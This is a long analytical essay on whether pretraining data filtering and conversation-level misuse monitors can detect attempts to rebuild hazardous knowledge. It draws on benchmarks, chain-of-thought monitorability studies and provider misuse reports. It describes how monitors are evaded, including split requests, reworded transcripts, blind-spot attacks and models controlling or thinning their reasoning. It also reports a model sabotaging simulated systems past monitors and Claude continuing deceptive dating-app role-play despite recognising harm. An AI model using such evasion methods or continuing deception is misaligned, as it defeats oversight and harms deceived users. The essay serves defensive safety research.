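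### When the path stays short

The easiest way to get around filtering is to give the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models did well when the prompt contained the abstract. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstract, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who also fine-tuned the model. If the model can search the web, the user may not have to find the paper.

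The original paper played this down in a footnote, on the grounds that a person with a search engine could find the same information without the model. Kyle O'Brien, its lead author, has since said that he was thinking too much about the chatbots of summer 2025. Although he could program, by autumn 2026 he was getting a great deal of help from AI agents that ran his experiments around the clock. An agent can find a document and then carry out work based on it, so the footnote's comparison with a search engine understates the risk.

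Some knowledge, like the tilt of Mars, comes only from measurement or experiment, so filtering it out closes the path instead of lengthening it. The published scores may depend heavily on such knowledge. One sample question from WMDP-Bio is about what researchers observed in a particular animal experiment, which nobody could deduce from general science. Others are about general requirements that a good reasoner could partly work out. The benchmark combines both kinds in a single score. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and they contrast this with tendencies such as toxicity, which filtering has not reliably suppressed. Precise facts from a few documents are often the ones that reasoning can't recover. Sorting the existing questions by whether general science implies the answer would be an easy first step towards testing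 the second premise.

At the other extreme, a derivation can be so short that filtering hardly delays it. *UnUnlearning* (2024) gives a harmless example in which a model learns that cats have ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. The developer then removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model can still rebuild it, because "big" and "striped" are still required for zebras and "cat" for cats. A user can describe a big striped cat in one sentence and ask about it.

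Unlearning experiments suggest that indirect questions can work just as quickly on real models. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compared direct questions about erased facts with multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine several facts. In most of the models tested, attacks recovered more from multi-hop questions than from direct ones after five unlearning methods. The indirect route was therefore often easier, and it could still fit in a single question. As in Wang and colleagues' experiment, though, the models had once learned the erased facts, whereas a perfectly filtered model would never have learned them.

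A strong reasoning model can also complete a long derivation in a single reply. In that case, filtering adds reasoning tokens but no queries, and the provider has to look for misuse in the reasoning chain, which *Experiments on monitors that watch whole conversations* covers.

### Can general science replace what the filter removed?

Critics of filtering doubt that it can stop a capable model for long. A user who can't get an answer by naming a weapon could describe what the device should do and let the model work out the rest. The text left after filtering may also contain what one critic called "shadows" of the missing knowledge, such as news reports, novels and unrelated experiments that together make that knowledge easy to reconstruct. These critics think the only reliable remedy is to remove most of physics and chemistry or to weaken the model's reasoning, and either would ruin the model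 for ordinary work. *UnUnlearning* makes the same point about a model that should help with school chemistry but not with explosives.

Some critics add that people once worked out every existing weapon without a model's help, so a sufficiently intelligent model could do so again. The comparison is imperfect because those people also had laboratories and years of failed attempts. A model restricted to reasoning has neither, though a user with a laboratory could supply results along the way. It may also be disproportionately hard for a model to invent something in its reasoning chain when its training data contained no trace of the pattern. When O'Brien and colleagues published their results in 2025, the critic who raised the objection conceded that language models had so far been poor at this sort of invention and might never manage it, but he warned that filtering might not work on more intelligent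 models. The filtering experiments do not test this, because they used small models and direct questions.

O'Brien first presented filtering as one of several simple measures that might together provide some safety, and he wanted to know whether developers could remove knowledge of offensive hacking without making models worse at ordinary software engineering. By autumn 2026 he was warning companies not to treat filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models, since attackers can supply the missing information in a prompt or restore it by fine-tuning. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* found that restoring it by fine-tuning was relatively cheap. O'Brien wrote that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models improve, and he regretted that his paper had presented filtering too optimistically.

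In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as the models grew. This is compatible with the previous claim because the two concern different abilities. A larger filtered model can fall further behind an unfiltered model of the same size in stored knowledge and still become better at working around the gap. The experiments measured only the gap in stored knowledge, and only in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, so they don't show which effect is larger in the strongest models.

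The case that filtering gains time holds despite this criticism. Lee and colleagues argue that models will probably be dangerous for a while before they can rederive what unlearning removed, and the same reasoning applies to filtering. But the detection argument depends on a narrower period, when a model can rebuild the missing knowledge but only by a long route. Before that period, filtering stops the model without monitoring. After it, the model rebuilds the knowledge too quickly for the extra steps to aid detection. Nobody has measured how long this period lasts, and it may already have ended for some subjects and not begun for others.

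### An experiment that would settle it

In *Unlearning as Ablation*, Yang (2025) proposes a test close to what is needed, although his aim is to find out whether language models can make discoveries. The tester picks a result, such as a mathematical theorem, and removes it from the model along with everything that leads to it, including paraphrases, intermediate results and indirect chains of reasoning. The model must then prove the theorem again using only basic axioms and tools. A computer program checks the proof, so no human has to judge it. Yang suggests a similar test with a well-known algorithm for searching text. He reports no results, and he would measure how often the model succeeds, not how long it takes.

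Testing the second premise would require two models with the same design and amount of training, one filtered and one not. Both would attempt the same harmless targets many times. In one condition, each model would get a single prompt and a large allowance for reasoning, and the tester would count tokens up to the first correct answer. In the other, a simulated user who doesn't know the answer would question the model in short exchanges, and the tester would count queries. Repeating both conditions with web search would show how much of the added length disappears when the models can look things up.

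The targets should include some that follow in one step, some that need a long derivation, and some that can only be found by measurement. The last group is a control. If the filtered model produces a measured value that should have been removed from its training data, the filter missed it, and the model's apparent derivations may also be recall.

Measurements of path length have to include failed attempts. If the filtered model succeeds in 20 attempts out of 100, those 20 are probably the quickest, and averaging only them would make the path look too short. The tester should instead report the share of attempts that have succeeded after each number of queries or tokens.

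The tester would then run the same monitor on both sets of conversations and compare how often it flags an attempt as a whole. A longer path gives the monitor more queries to flag, but a lower chance of a flag per query can cancel that benefit.

O'Brien and colleagues' public models are too weak for long derivations. A model trained only on old text might serve as a rough substitute. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a conversational model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930. A tester could ask it to derive Claude Shannon's 1948 formula for the average information in a message, which requires only probabilities and logarithms. As a control, the tester could ask for the mass of the muon, a particle that physicists discovered in 1936. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1929 would not work, because prompting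 does not reliably suppress later knowledge.

An experiment with Talkie would still need a matching modern model of the same size for comparison. Talkie also lacks nearly a century of knowledge on every subject, so it might take longer for reasons unrelated to a targeted filter. A developer that already trains filtered and unfiltered versions of a strong reasoning model could run a much cleaner test, and it could publish the results because the targets would be harmless.

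## Experiments on monitors that watch whole conversations

Filtering may lengthen the path to a dangerous answer, but this benefits the provider only if the extra steps help a monitor tell an attacker from an ordinary user. Researchers have tested this mainly on tasks that a user splits into several requests. Monitors that read the whole conversation recognise most of these tasks, but at that detection rate they raise too many false alarms for a large service to handle. When a model completes a derivation in a single reply, the provider has to read the reasoning chain instead, which works only if the model writes its reasoning down.

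### How a conversation becomes a flag

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, by Aniruddh Pramod, James Oldfield and Adel Bibi of the University of Oxford, describes a monitor by what it reads, how often it scores, and how it produces a score. A monitor may read only the latest message or everything up to that point, and it may score every message or only the model's replies. In most of the paper's tests, a language model follows written instructions to rate suspicion from 1 to 10. The provider picks a threshold, and the monitor raises a flag the first time a score reaches it. A lower threshold catches more attackers but also flags more innocent people.

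A harmful task is harder to catch when it is split into innocuous requests than when it is requested outright. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues (2025) built a monitor for such split tasks in *Monitoring decomposition attacks in LLMs with lightweight sequential monitors*. According to Pramod and colleagues, after each request the monitor estimates how likely all the user's requests so far are to serve a harmful goal, and it halts the conversation once the estimate crosses a threshold. Chen's team tried ten language models as the monitor. A small model did better than reasoning models, at a fraction of the cost, if its instructions included worked examples or asked it to reason step by step. However, their scoring gave full credit for a flag on the first request, so a good result doesn't show that the monitor had much evidence when it raised the flag.

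### Tasks split over several requests

Pramod and colleagues built their benchmark partly from the same requests. They took 582 harmful goals, each spread over 3 to 13 requests (median seven), and 583 harmless tasks with the same structure. An open-weight model, Gemma 4, played an AI agent that carries out the requests with tools such as email and a terminal, and it also simulated the tools' output. The full benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts, including versions with harmless requests mixed in, versions where the agent refuses, and a separate set on prompt injection, where the malicious instruction comes from something the agent reads rather than from the user.

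The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations and compared them by AUC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They also measured recall, the share of harmful conversations that a monitor flags, with the threshold set to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations.

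A third measure, timing, gives a monitor credit only if its first flag falls inside a window that the researchers marked in each harmful conversation. The window opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the final goal. The median window is 10 messages long. The table gives results for four designs, all with Gemma 4 as the monitor.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag inside the window | Inside the window, threshold fixed in advance |
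|---|---|---|---|---|
| The latest reply alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 33% |
| The overall goal, from the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 4% |
| The latest action, in light of the whole conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 21% |
| Suspicious quotations picked from the whole conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 38% |

AUC measures performance across all possible thresholds. The next two columns each use the permitted threshold that gives the best result on the test conversations themselves. In the last column, the researchers set the threshold beforehand on a separate group of harmless conversations, as a provider would have to. Doing so made little difference to recall but lowered most of the timing scores.

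Comparing the first row with the others supports the fourth premise, that extra steps carry usable evidence. A monitor that judges each reply alone misses 22% of the harmful conversations, whereas those that use the whole conversation miss between 4% and 7%. Pramod and colleagues repeated the comparison with nine models as monitors, and for every model, judging the overall goal gave an AUC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than judging single replies. In a side test on 50 harmful conversations, the monitor that judges the overall goal reached an AUC of about 0.89 from the first eight messages. It reached 0.96 on the full set of complete conversations, in which the harmful ones average about 30 messages. The two samples differ, but the gap suggests that evidence keeps accumulating as a conversation goes on.

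None of this directly tests whether a longer route to the same goal is easier to detect than a shorter one. A direct test would need several versions of each task, with the same goal spread over different numbers of requests. The harmful tasks also involve actions such as sending a fraudulent email or logging in with stolen credentials, which reveal the purpose well before the end. A scientific derivation may contain no such action, and its early steps may look like coursework. Misuse is therefore probably easier to detect in the benchmark than it would be on a filtered model.

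Mixing in harmless requests had surprisingly little effect on detection. The researchers inserted one into about half the gaps between harmful requests, which lengthened the average harmful conversation from 30 messages to 42. Recall with Gemma 4 fell by one to five percentage points, depending on the design, and AUC changed by at most 0.012. Each harmless request would lower the score in a monitor that adds points for flagged queries and subtracts them for clean ones, but a language model that reads the whole conversation can pick out the requests that belong together. However, the test used only about one harmless request for every two harmful ones.

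A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after each message has to process about four times as much text when the conversation doubles in length, so filtering that makes a hazardous derivation longer also increases the computation needed to monitor it. Using a small monitor offsets some of this increase, and a model with only 2 billion parameters still reached an AUC of 0.94 when judging the overall goal. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before each score was not worth the expense. With one monitoring model, it produced 38 to 113 times as much output and slightly lowered the AUC, and with another it raised the AUC by at most 0.04.

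### Flags that come early

The low timing scores understate how useful the monitors would be to a provider trying to catch a misuser, because almost all the first flags outside the window came too early. No more than 3% of harmful conversations got their first flag too late. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 early flags. Eighteen fell on preparation, such as drafting a fraudulent message that the agent had not yet sent. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, so the window should have opened sooner, and only one had no basis. Opening the window four messages earlier raised the share of correctly timed flags by 14 to 27 percentage points.

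Whether an early flag is a fault depends on the provider's purpose. It may be a nuisance if the monitor halts an agent in the middle of legitimate work. If someone is trying to make a biological weapon, the provider would much prefer a flag during preparation to one at the last step. The position of the window is also uncertain. A language model marked the message where each window starts. A model from another developer marked 40 of the same conversations and chose the same message in only 27.

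Pramod and colleagues also cut harmful conversations short at the first harmful step and added a refusal by the agent. The monitor that judges the overall goal still flagged 82% to 99% of these conversations, depending on the model it used. Monitors that judge the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% with most models. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because no harm follows, although they acknowledge that the harmful request is grounds for suspicion. Account-level monitoring should probably keep these flags, since a user whose request fails may try again. A filtered model will often fail partway through a derivation, and those failed attempts can also count as evidence against the account.

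### The cost in false alarms

The benchmark allows a monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. At that limit, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would have 100,000 false alarms daily, and because attackers are rare, nearly every alarm would be false. In Greenblatt's example, specialists could audit 0.1% of queries. With seven queries per conversation, that is about 0.7% of conversations, so the benchmark's limit is about fourteen times looser.

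AUC is a poor guide to how a monitor would perform under a stricter limit. A monitor that ranks 5% of harmless conversations above every harmful one and the other 95% below would have an AUC of 0.95, but it could not catch any attacker without also flagging that 5%. Pramod and colleagues found a similar problem when they tried a 2% limit with Gemma 4 on three monitor designs and two kinds of attack. In five of the six combinations, so many harmless conversations received the top score that the only threshold that met the limit flagged nothing. Several of Chen's prompts had this problem even at a 10% limit. The versions with worked examples, which had done well in the original study, gave the top score to between 10% and 31% of harmless conversations.

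Some of this comes from the crude scale, and a monitor with finer scores could meet stricter limits. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 suggests how many attacks a monitor would miss under those limits. With Haiku as the monitor, a threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of harmless conversations, so the researchers had to use 10. At that threshold, it flagged 55% of the harmful conversations and none of the roughly 130 harmless ones. With so few harmless conversations, the true false positive rate could still be about 2%. A monitor that flags half of harmful conversations would be useful if an attacker needs several conversations and the misses are independent.

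A provider can also tolerate more false alarms if a flag has mild consequences. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026) of the model. A biologist flagged by mistake would get less help but keep their account. A provider could also pass flagged conversations to a more expensive monitor, so that people read only the conversations both monitors flag.

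The three-flag rule could also apply to whole conversations. Suppose an attacker needs three conversations, and the provider acts only if the monitor flags all three. If the monitor flags 10% of harmless conversations and 94% of harmful ones, and its errors are independent, the rule would catch 83% of attackers and wrongly flag 0.1% of innocent users with three conversations. It would again wrongly flag researchers in sensitive fields more often than this.

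The benchmark scores each conversation separately, so it doesn't test detection across conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard called safety context, which combines signals from different conversations. OpenAI tested it on difficult exchanges about self-harm and violence, where a single message usually doesn't reveal the user's intention. Astra responded more safely than earlier models, but the test measured only the model's replies, not how many innocent users such a system would flag.

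These results also come from conversations that nobody designed to defeat the monitor. In a small trial, Pramod and colleagues had a language model reword 40 harmful conversations that a monitor had caught, without changing the agent's actions. Only one then escaped the monitor that judges the latest action. They contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench (Najt and colleagues, 2026), a set of 40 attacks in which a misbehaving AI agent chooses actions to suit its cover story. A Claude Opus 4.6 monitor, set to a 1% false positive rate, missed the same 20 attacks in all ten trials, so they appear to fall in a blind spot. A human misuser falls between the two cases, with more freedom than the rewording model but less control over the agent's actions than the agent itself.

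### Long reasoning within one reply

If the derivation happens within one reply, the provider can still read the whole reasoning chain, including the parts the user never sees. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 kinds of test in which a second model had to infer something about a reasoning model's behaviour. Monitors that read the chain did far better than those that saw only actions and answers, and longer chains were easier to monitor. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, describes leading models as generally but not perfectly monitorable.

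One group of these tests closely resembles the task of detecting a derivation. The model solves a problem that has only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs particular theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps it took. In other tests, the monitor looks for misbehaviour by the model, such as cheating on a coding task. None of the tests involves a user who wants dangerous knowledge, but they are still relevant because the detection argument depends on the link between length and legibility.

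OpenAI also found that a smaller model reasoning for longer can perform about as well as a larger one reasoning briefly, and that its chain of thought is easier to monitor, though it uses more computation. A provider could use this approach only for biology questions. It can also ask the model follow-up questions after a suspicious reply and read the new reasoning. In early trials, these questions helped the monitor, particularly when the original chain of thought was short.

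More recent results are less encouraging. OpenAI's safety overview of Astra reports that it is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. According to the system card, Astra tends to write shorter chains of thought, sometimes almost empty ones, and often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. The gap narrowed when both models wrote long chains, but remained in some tests. Astra's actions and final answers revealed more than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, but a monitor that saw these along with the chains still did worse on Astra for most chain lengths.

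Astra can also control what it writes in its chain of thought. Earlier research by OpenAI had found that reasoning models struggled to do this, even when told they were being monitored, and that they got worse at it as they reasoned for longer. The newer tests give the model an instruction about the form or content of its reasoning, for example to use only lowercase letters. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. These instructions come from the user, so a human misuser can influence a hosted model's reasoning text, which weakens the detection argument.

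But a model that can control the text of its chain may still be unable to hide a derivation. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra answered a trivia question correctly while its chain described something unrelated, but the question only required it to remember a name. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal reasoning that a task requires, and it concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This favours filtering, because a model that has memorised a dangerous answer might give it with an empty chain, whereas one that never learned the answer would have to work it out in writing. No experiment has compared filtered and unfiltered models in this way, so this advantage is inferred from tests on other tasks.

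OpenAI cautions that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. In one, Astra had to sabotage a simulated version of OpenAI's own systems while doing ordinary programming. It was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at getting past monitors that read only the chain of thought. It almost never got past a specialised monitor that also saw its actions, but OpenAI had tuned that monitor to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms. OpenAI's production monitors did less well, and Astra sometimes avoided being flagged at the priority level that alerts the security team.

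The favourable result for long derivations may not last. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that runs text through the same layers of the network repeatedly and so allows more computation between written words. Several safety experts told the magazine that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people can no longer read a model's reasoning at all. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the system card, calls it very likely that within a year reading a model's chain of thought will no longer be enough for the purposes developers now use it for. However, OpenAI says it will not accept further losses of monitorability beyond a limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned.

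### Hazards the monitor has never seen

A legible chain of reasoning is useful only if the monitor can recognise where it leads. A recalled recipe probably resembles the documents it came from, with the same names, quantities and order of steps, so a classifier trained on such documents can recognise it. A derivation may reach the same result by an unpublished route. In the Mars example, a classifier trained on astronomy texts might detect a table of planetary periods but miss a line of algebra about the number 1.524. Classifiers in real use also miss some familiar dangers (see *What providers have seen in real use*).

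Safety classifiers can do poorly on dangers outside their training. Pramod and colleagues tested two existing classifiers, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, which sort text into fixed categories of harm. On tasks split over several requests, they reached AUCs of 0.91 and 0.90. Neither has a category for prompt injection, and their AUCs on it were only 0.80 and 0.63. Giving Llama Guard a list of categories written for the benchmark did not change its prompt injection score. The researchers also note that nobody can list every harmful goal in advance, so any benchmark probably overstates how safe a monitored system is.

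The provider has a good reply to this objection. It had to find the dangerous documents to filter them out of the model's training data, so it can train the monitor on them. Because the monitor only returns a score, it can safely be trained on information the model must not reveal, provided the company keeps the monitor's weights secure. A monitor trained on the astronomy texts will recognise 687 days as the missing number, however the model derived it. The reply fits the detection argument well, because someone trying to rebuild filtered knowledge is by definition trying to reach something in the withheld documents.

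A monitor that watches whole conversations works best when the derivation takes place within one reply, because the provider can still withhold the answer even if the monitor detects it only near the end. If the user has spread the work over many queries, they already have the earlier steps by the time the monitor detects the last one. Training on documents may also prepare a monitor poorly for reasoning chains, which are a different kind of text. Anthropic's filtering experiment found a similar problem when a classifier that had done well on artificial documents failed on real ones. A provider could reduce the mismatch by having its own models attempt the derivations under secure conditions and training the monitor on the resulting chains.

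Withheld documents are of little use against a danger that none of them describes, such as a new variant that the model reasons its way to. The monitor then has to follow the science and judge the consequences itself. OpenAI's experiments suggest that its success depends partly on ability and effort. More capable models made better monitors, and extra reasoning by the monitor helped more when it could read the chain. In the Oxford experiments, however, step-by-step reasoning added little or nothing, perhaps because the monitors were small and the tasks needed no expertise.

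*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) uses physics questions at the limit of what models can solve to test whether monitors can judge reasoning. A monitor that checked only conclusions would approve every case. A monitor for new biological hazards would face a similar test. It would probably have to know at least as much biology as the model it watches, and the provider would have to run it on enough traffic to catch a danger that the provider cannot describe in advance.

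## What providers have seen in real use

Laboratory tests provide little evidence about the fifth premise, that a provider can act before the user finishes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including five in biology and six connected with conventional weapons. Some users had worked with its model Claude for weeks, and one needed about an hour. Anthropic mentions several things that exposed such users, including a blocked request and a link to a banned network of accounts, but it does not cite the length of the work as the reason in any of these eleven cases.

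### The layers of a deployed system

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes two tiers of protection against chemical and biological weapons. The more capable models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, have classifiers that check prompts and replies in real time and block information someone would need to make a weapon. For weaker models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, the company relies mainly on refusal training, usage rules and a way for people to report dangerous replies. It considers these models too limited to add much risk even if a user had unrestricted access.

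A real-time classifier has to decide within moments, and its mistakes interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a strict biology classifier and later retrained the classifier to block many fewer harmless requests, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*. Dual-use research still generally triggers the new version.

Offline monitoring examines stored conversations later, when there is time for a slower model that uses more compute to read them. This makes it well suited to adding up weak evidence over weeks, as the detection argument requires. In 2025 Anthropic planned to use it to find jailbreaks in circulation, but by February 2026 the company had made it a lower priority because the results were not useful enough to act on. That decision seems to have concerned the search for jailbreaks, and investigators evidently still read stored conversations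 once they have a suspect.

These investigators follow up automated flags and their own leads, and look for other accounts that belong to the same user. Anthropic also pays outsiders up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak that works across a set of harmful biology questions, and more than 100 hackers take part each month. Contractors search the dark web for jailbreaks and stolen access keys. This work addresses shared blind spots.

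The last layer is bans and referrals, or milder responses such as OpenAI's stricter refusals for flagged users. Referrals are most routine in child protection. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases. About 84% came from matching files against known abuse images and 13% from a classifier that recognises new ones. The split may reflect what people upload as much as what the tools can find. But matching only detects files that are already on a list, which a newly derived answer to a scientific question would not be.

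None of these layers helps if traffic bypasses them. Anthropic disclosed such a gap in its second risk report, from August 2026, as The Next Web recounts in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude. About 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges with the models there, and the setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the logging of flagged traffic. Anthropic had overlooked these platforms in its February report, and has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, thezvi (2026) remarks that someone who claims to have got around the classifiers may well have used a route that never passes through them.

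Because the transcripts still existed, Anthropic could search them afterwards, which amounted to a large trial of offline monitoring. The Next Web reports that Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message and marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, another 378 came from test attacks, and 62 remained unexplained. Staff read the 62 and 30 of the test attacks, and found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations with dual-use potential. The search marked one unexplained transcript for every two million exchanges, so searching stored conversations can produce few enough alarms for people to read them all. Judging how much the search missed would also require knowing how many test attacks it failed to mark.

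Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This reasoning depends on an assumption close to the second premise. In February, Anthropic wrote that non-experts trying to make a biological weapon would probably need dozens of queries over weeks or months. It therefore worries most about jailbreaks that keep working and don't degrade the answers. It admits that someone might instead get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone, and is less confident in its safeguards against that.

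thezvi agrees that long use is probably more dangerous but thinks a single interaction could already help substantially. A weapons project may be stuck on one particular problem, and one good answer could solve it. If so, the length of the whole project says little about how many queries the provider will see.

### Five cases in biology

To Anthropic's knowledge, no company had previously published evidence that people might be using its platform to develop biological weapons. The five cases differ in how long the work took and what the classifier did.

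| Subject | Use of Claude | Effect of the classifier | Reported signal or ground for a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | A grant application | Blocked every related exchange at first | The blocked request and a military institute |
| Avian influenza | Thousands of messages over several weeks | Confined the work to the weakest models | Anthropic does not say what came first |
| Orthopoxviruses | A grant application drafted in about an hour | None | Logins linked to a banned network |
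| Venoms | A catalogue and design software | Very little | Breach of regional rules |
| Toxins | Several projects and progress reports | Very little | Breach of regional rules |

In May 2026 the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. It also blocked all the related exchanges. Because the work was to take place at a military research institute, Anthropic investigated further and found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it does not offer Claude.

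Anthropic banned the accounts within the month and informed other laboratories and the authorities. The operator returned within days and later sent sensitive requests to more permissive models. Claude also gave editorial help with the same chikungunya research after the bans. Any suspicion that had built up around the old accounts carried over only if investigators could recognise the new ones.

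The avian influenza case offered far more to observe, because a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while studying how the virus adapts to mammals. All of this work took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because the classifiers on the better models block it. Anthropic judges that these models gave limited help, mostly clerical support with data analysis and study design. The real-time layer worked well in that respect, since it limited the help available to the researcher without anyone having to identify them first.

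It may also have moved the work to where the provider was watching less closely. In February, Anthropic had not listed real-time classifiers among the protections for either model. Apart from what the researcher asked, the account had some suspicious features, including a concealed location in an unsupported region. Anthropic does not say whether these features, the content or the volume led to the account's discovery in May 2026.

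If the researcher sent at least 1,000 hazardous queries before any monitor flagged one, the chance of a flag per query was probably below 0.3%, compared with 5% in Greenblatt's example. Alternatively, monitors may have raised flags that nobody acted on, or investigators may have noticed early and kept watching. The published account fits all three explanations, which have very different implications for the detection argument.

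The orthopoxvirus case left almost no time for observation. In about an hour, a user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on these viruses, which include the cause of smallpox. The classifier did not intervene because the research was dual-use and its stated aim was to weaken a virus. The evidence Anthropic reports against the account concerns its operator, who logged in through infrastructure shared with a banned group of accounts. The account was a reseller relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, and it exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a matter of days. That total was unusual, but this user may have contributed only a normal volume of messages.

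An auditor could hardly have stopped that conversation, because only the real-time classifier was fast enough, and it had not blocked the work. However, a grant application comes before long laboratory work, so a referral could still be useful after the provider's own detection window has closed. A referral would not be useful in the same way if the answer had solved the last problem in a project already under way.

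The venom and toxin cases show a different limit. One researcher compiled a catalogue of venom peptides, which are short proteins, and built software to design new ones, with painkillers among the stated aims. Another redesigned toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to describe some of the agents vaguely in progress reports. Anthropic says the classifier left most of this work alone by design. It is meant to keep novices from making known weapons capable of catastrophe, but these users were scientists studying new compounds that could become medicines or poisons.

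Anthropic banned both accounts in May 2026 for breaking its rules on supported regions. The same research from a permitted country would not have broken those rules and might well have continued. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't allow the benefits of such work while preventing the harm, because it can't reliably identify a user's intentions. It also concludes that frontier biology needs trusted access programmes. This is a problem for the detection argument because even a long record of queries may accurately describe a legitimate project.

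In a broader search based on users' affiliations, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. Searching a small group like this eases the base-rate problem, because suspicious work is probably more common there than among all users. But it misses people whose affiliation is unknown or unremarkable, and it treats many ordinary scientists as suspects.

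### Weapons projects under observation

A group in northern Yemen got much further before Anthropic banned its accounts. It used several instances of Claude to develop software for a guided rocket and two missile programmes, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. According to Anthropic, safeguards blocked many requests but not all, and the group spread the work over sessions that did not individually reveal its full purpose. The group test-fired a guided rocket before the ban. The test seems to have failed, since the group returned within hours to ask Claude why. It had also built a simulation toolkit that would keep working without Claude.

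This is the clearest published case of a provider acting too late to prevent substantial progress. The evidence may have been strong enough to act on sooner. The three-flag rule would have singled out the group if every blocked request counted as a flag and Anthropic could link the sessions. But the rule might also single out engineering students and hobbyists, and Anthropic does not say how much time passed between the first block and the ban. It says an internal investigation into suspected weapons development led to the discovery, but not what prompted that investigation. Anthropic has recently added classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives, so its earlier classifiers were probably less suited to detecting this kind of work.

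Long projects give investigators more evidence of purpose. A user in China went through 12 versions of a software suite for electronic warfare, which means detecting, jamming or deceiving an opponent's radar and communications. Midway, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. That choice was stronger evidence of purpose than questions about radar, which an engineer could have many reasons to ask. Account details and flagged content also pointed to Chinese military research institutions.

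In another case, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers, request quotations and draft tender documents. Anthropic describes the individual requests as seemingly mundane, but the same user also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purpose as evading European trade controls. A monitor that read the whole account could have used the briefings to interpret the other requests, most of which gave little sign of misuse on their own. This supports the Oxford finding that monitors do better when they consider the entire conversation, although here the relevant evidence may have been spread over several conversations.

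Stated purposes can also mislead. A user in China who produced a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system claimed to work for an American defence manufacturer. Anthropic thinks the user was linked to a Chinese defence manufacturer and that the proposal was meant for the Chinese navy. Greenblatt suggested that monitors might consider a user's reasons for access, but a false reason could make a long series of weapons queries look legitimate.

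Few of the cases allow even a rough estimate of how long detection took. A Russian team started building software for a swarm of attack drones in mid-May 2026. Since the published cases run only to August, Anthropic must have stopped the team within about three and a half months. The team had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. By the time it was banned, it had tested the software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. Detection within several months may therefore catch such a team, but only after it has learned a good deal. A sixth case, in which a user gathered public information on microwave weapons for Chinese officials, took dozens of sessions, but Anthropic gives no dates.

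### When volume matters

Traffic volume is most useful for detecting misuse that requires many queries. Distillation, in which one model learns from another's replies, can take millions of exchanges. Anthropic attributes the largest unauthorised campaign it has measured to Alibaba. That campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, though this averaged fewer than 900 a day per account. Someone reconstructing a hazardous answer over a few hundred queries would produce far less traffic.

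Another laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests to test different ways of extracting Claude's hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory then used the successful methods in a larger campaign. Greenblatt hoped that a provider would ban attackers before they had much practice, but thousands of failures did not stop this laboratory.

In a network of more than 20 dating apps, by contrast, the volume was high but individual conversations looked harmless. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages while posing as people to at least 25,000 users. Anthropic found that the instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service, and nothing in an exchange revealed that the customers thought they were talking to humans. In a few sampled cases, Claude identified harm in its reasoning but continued the role. A separate monitor could have used that reasoning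 as evidence.

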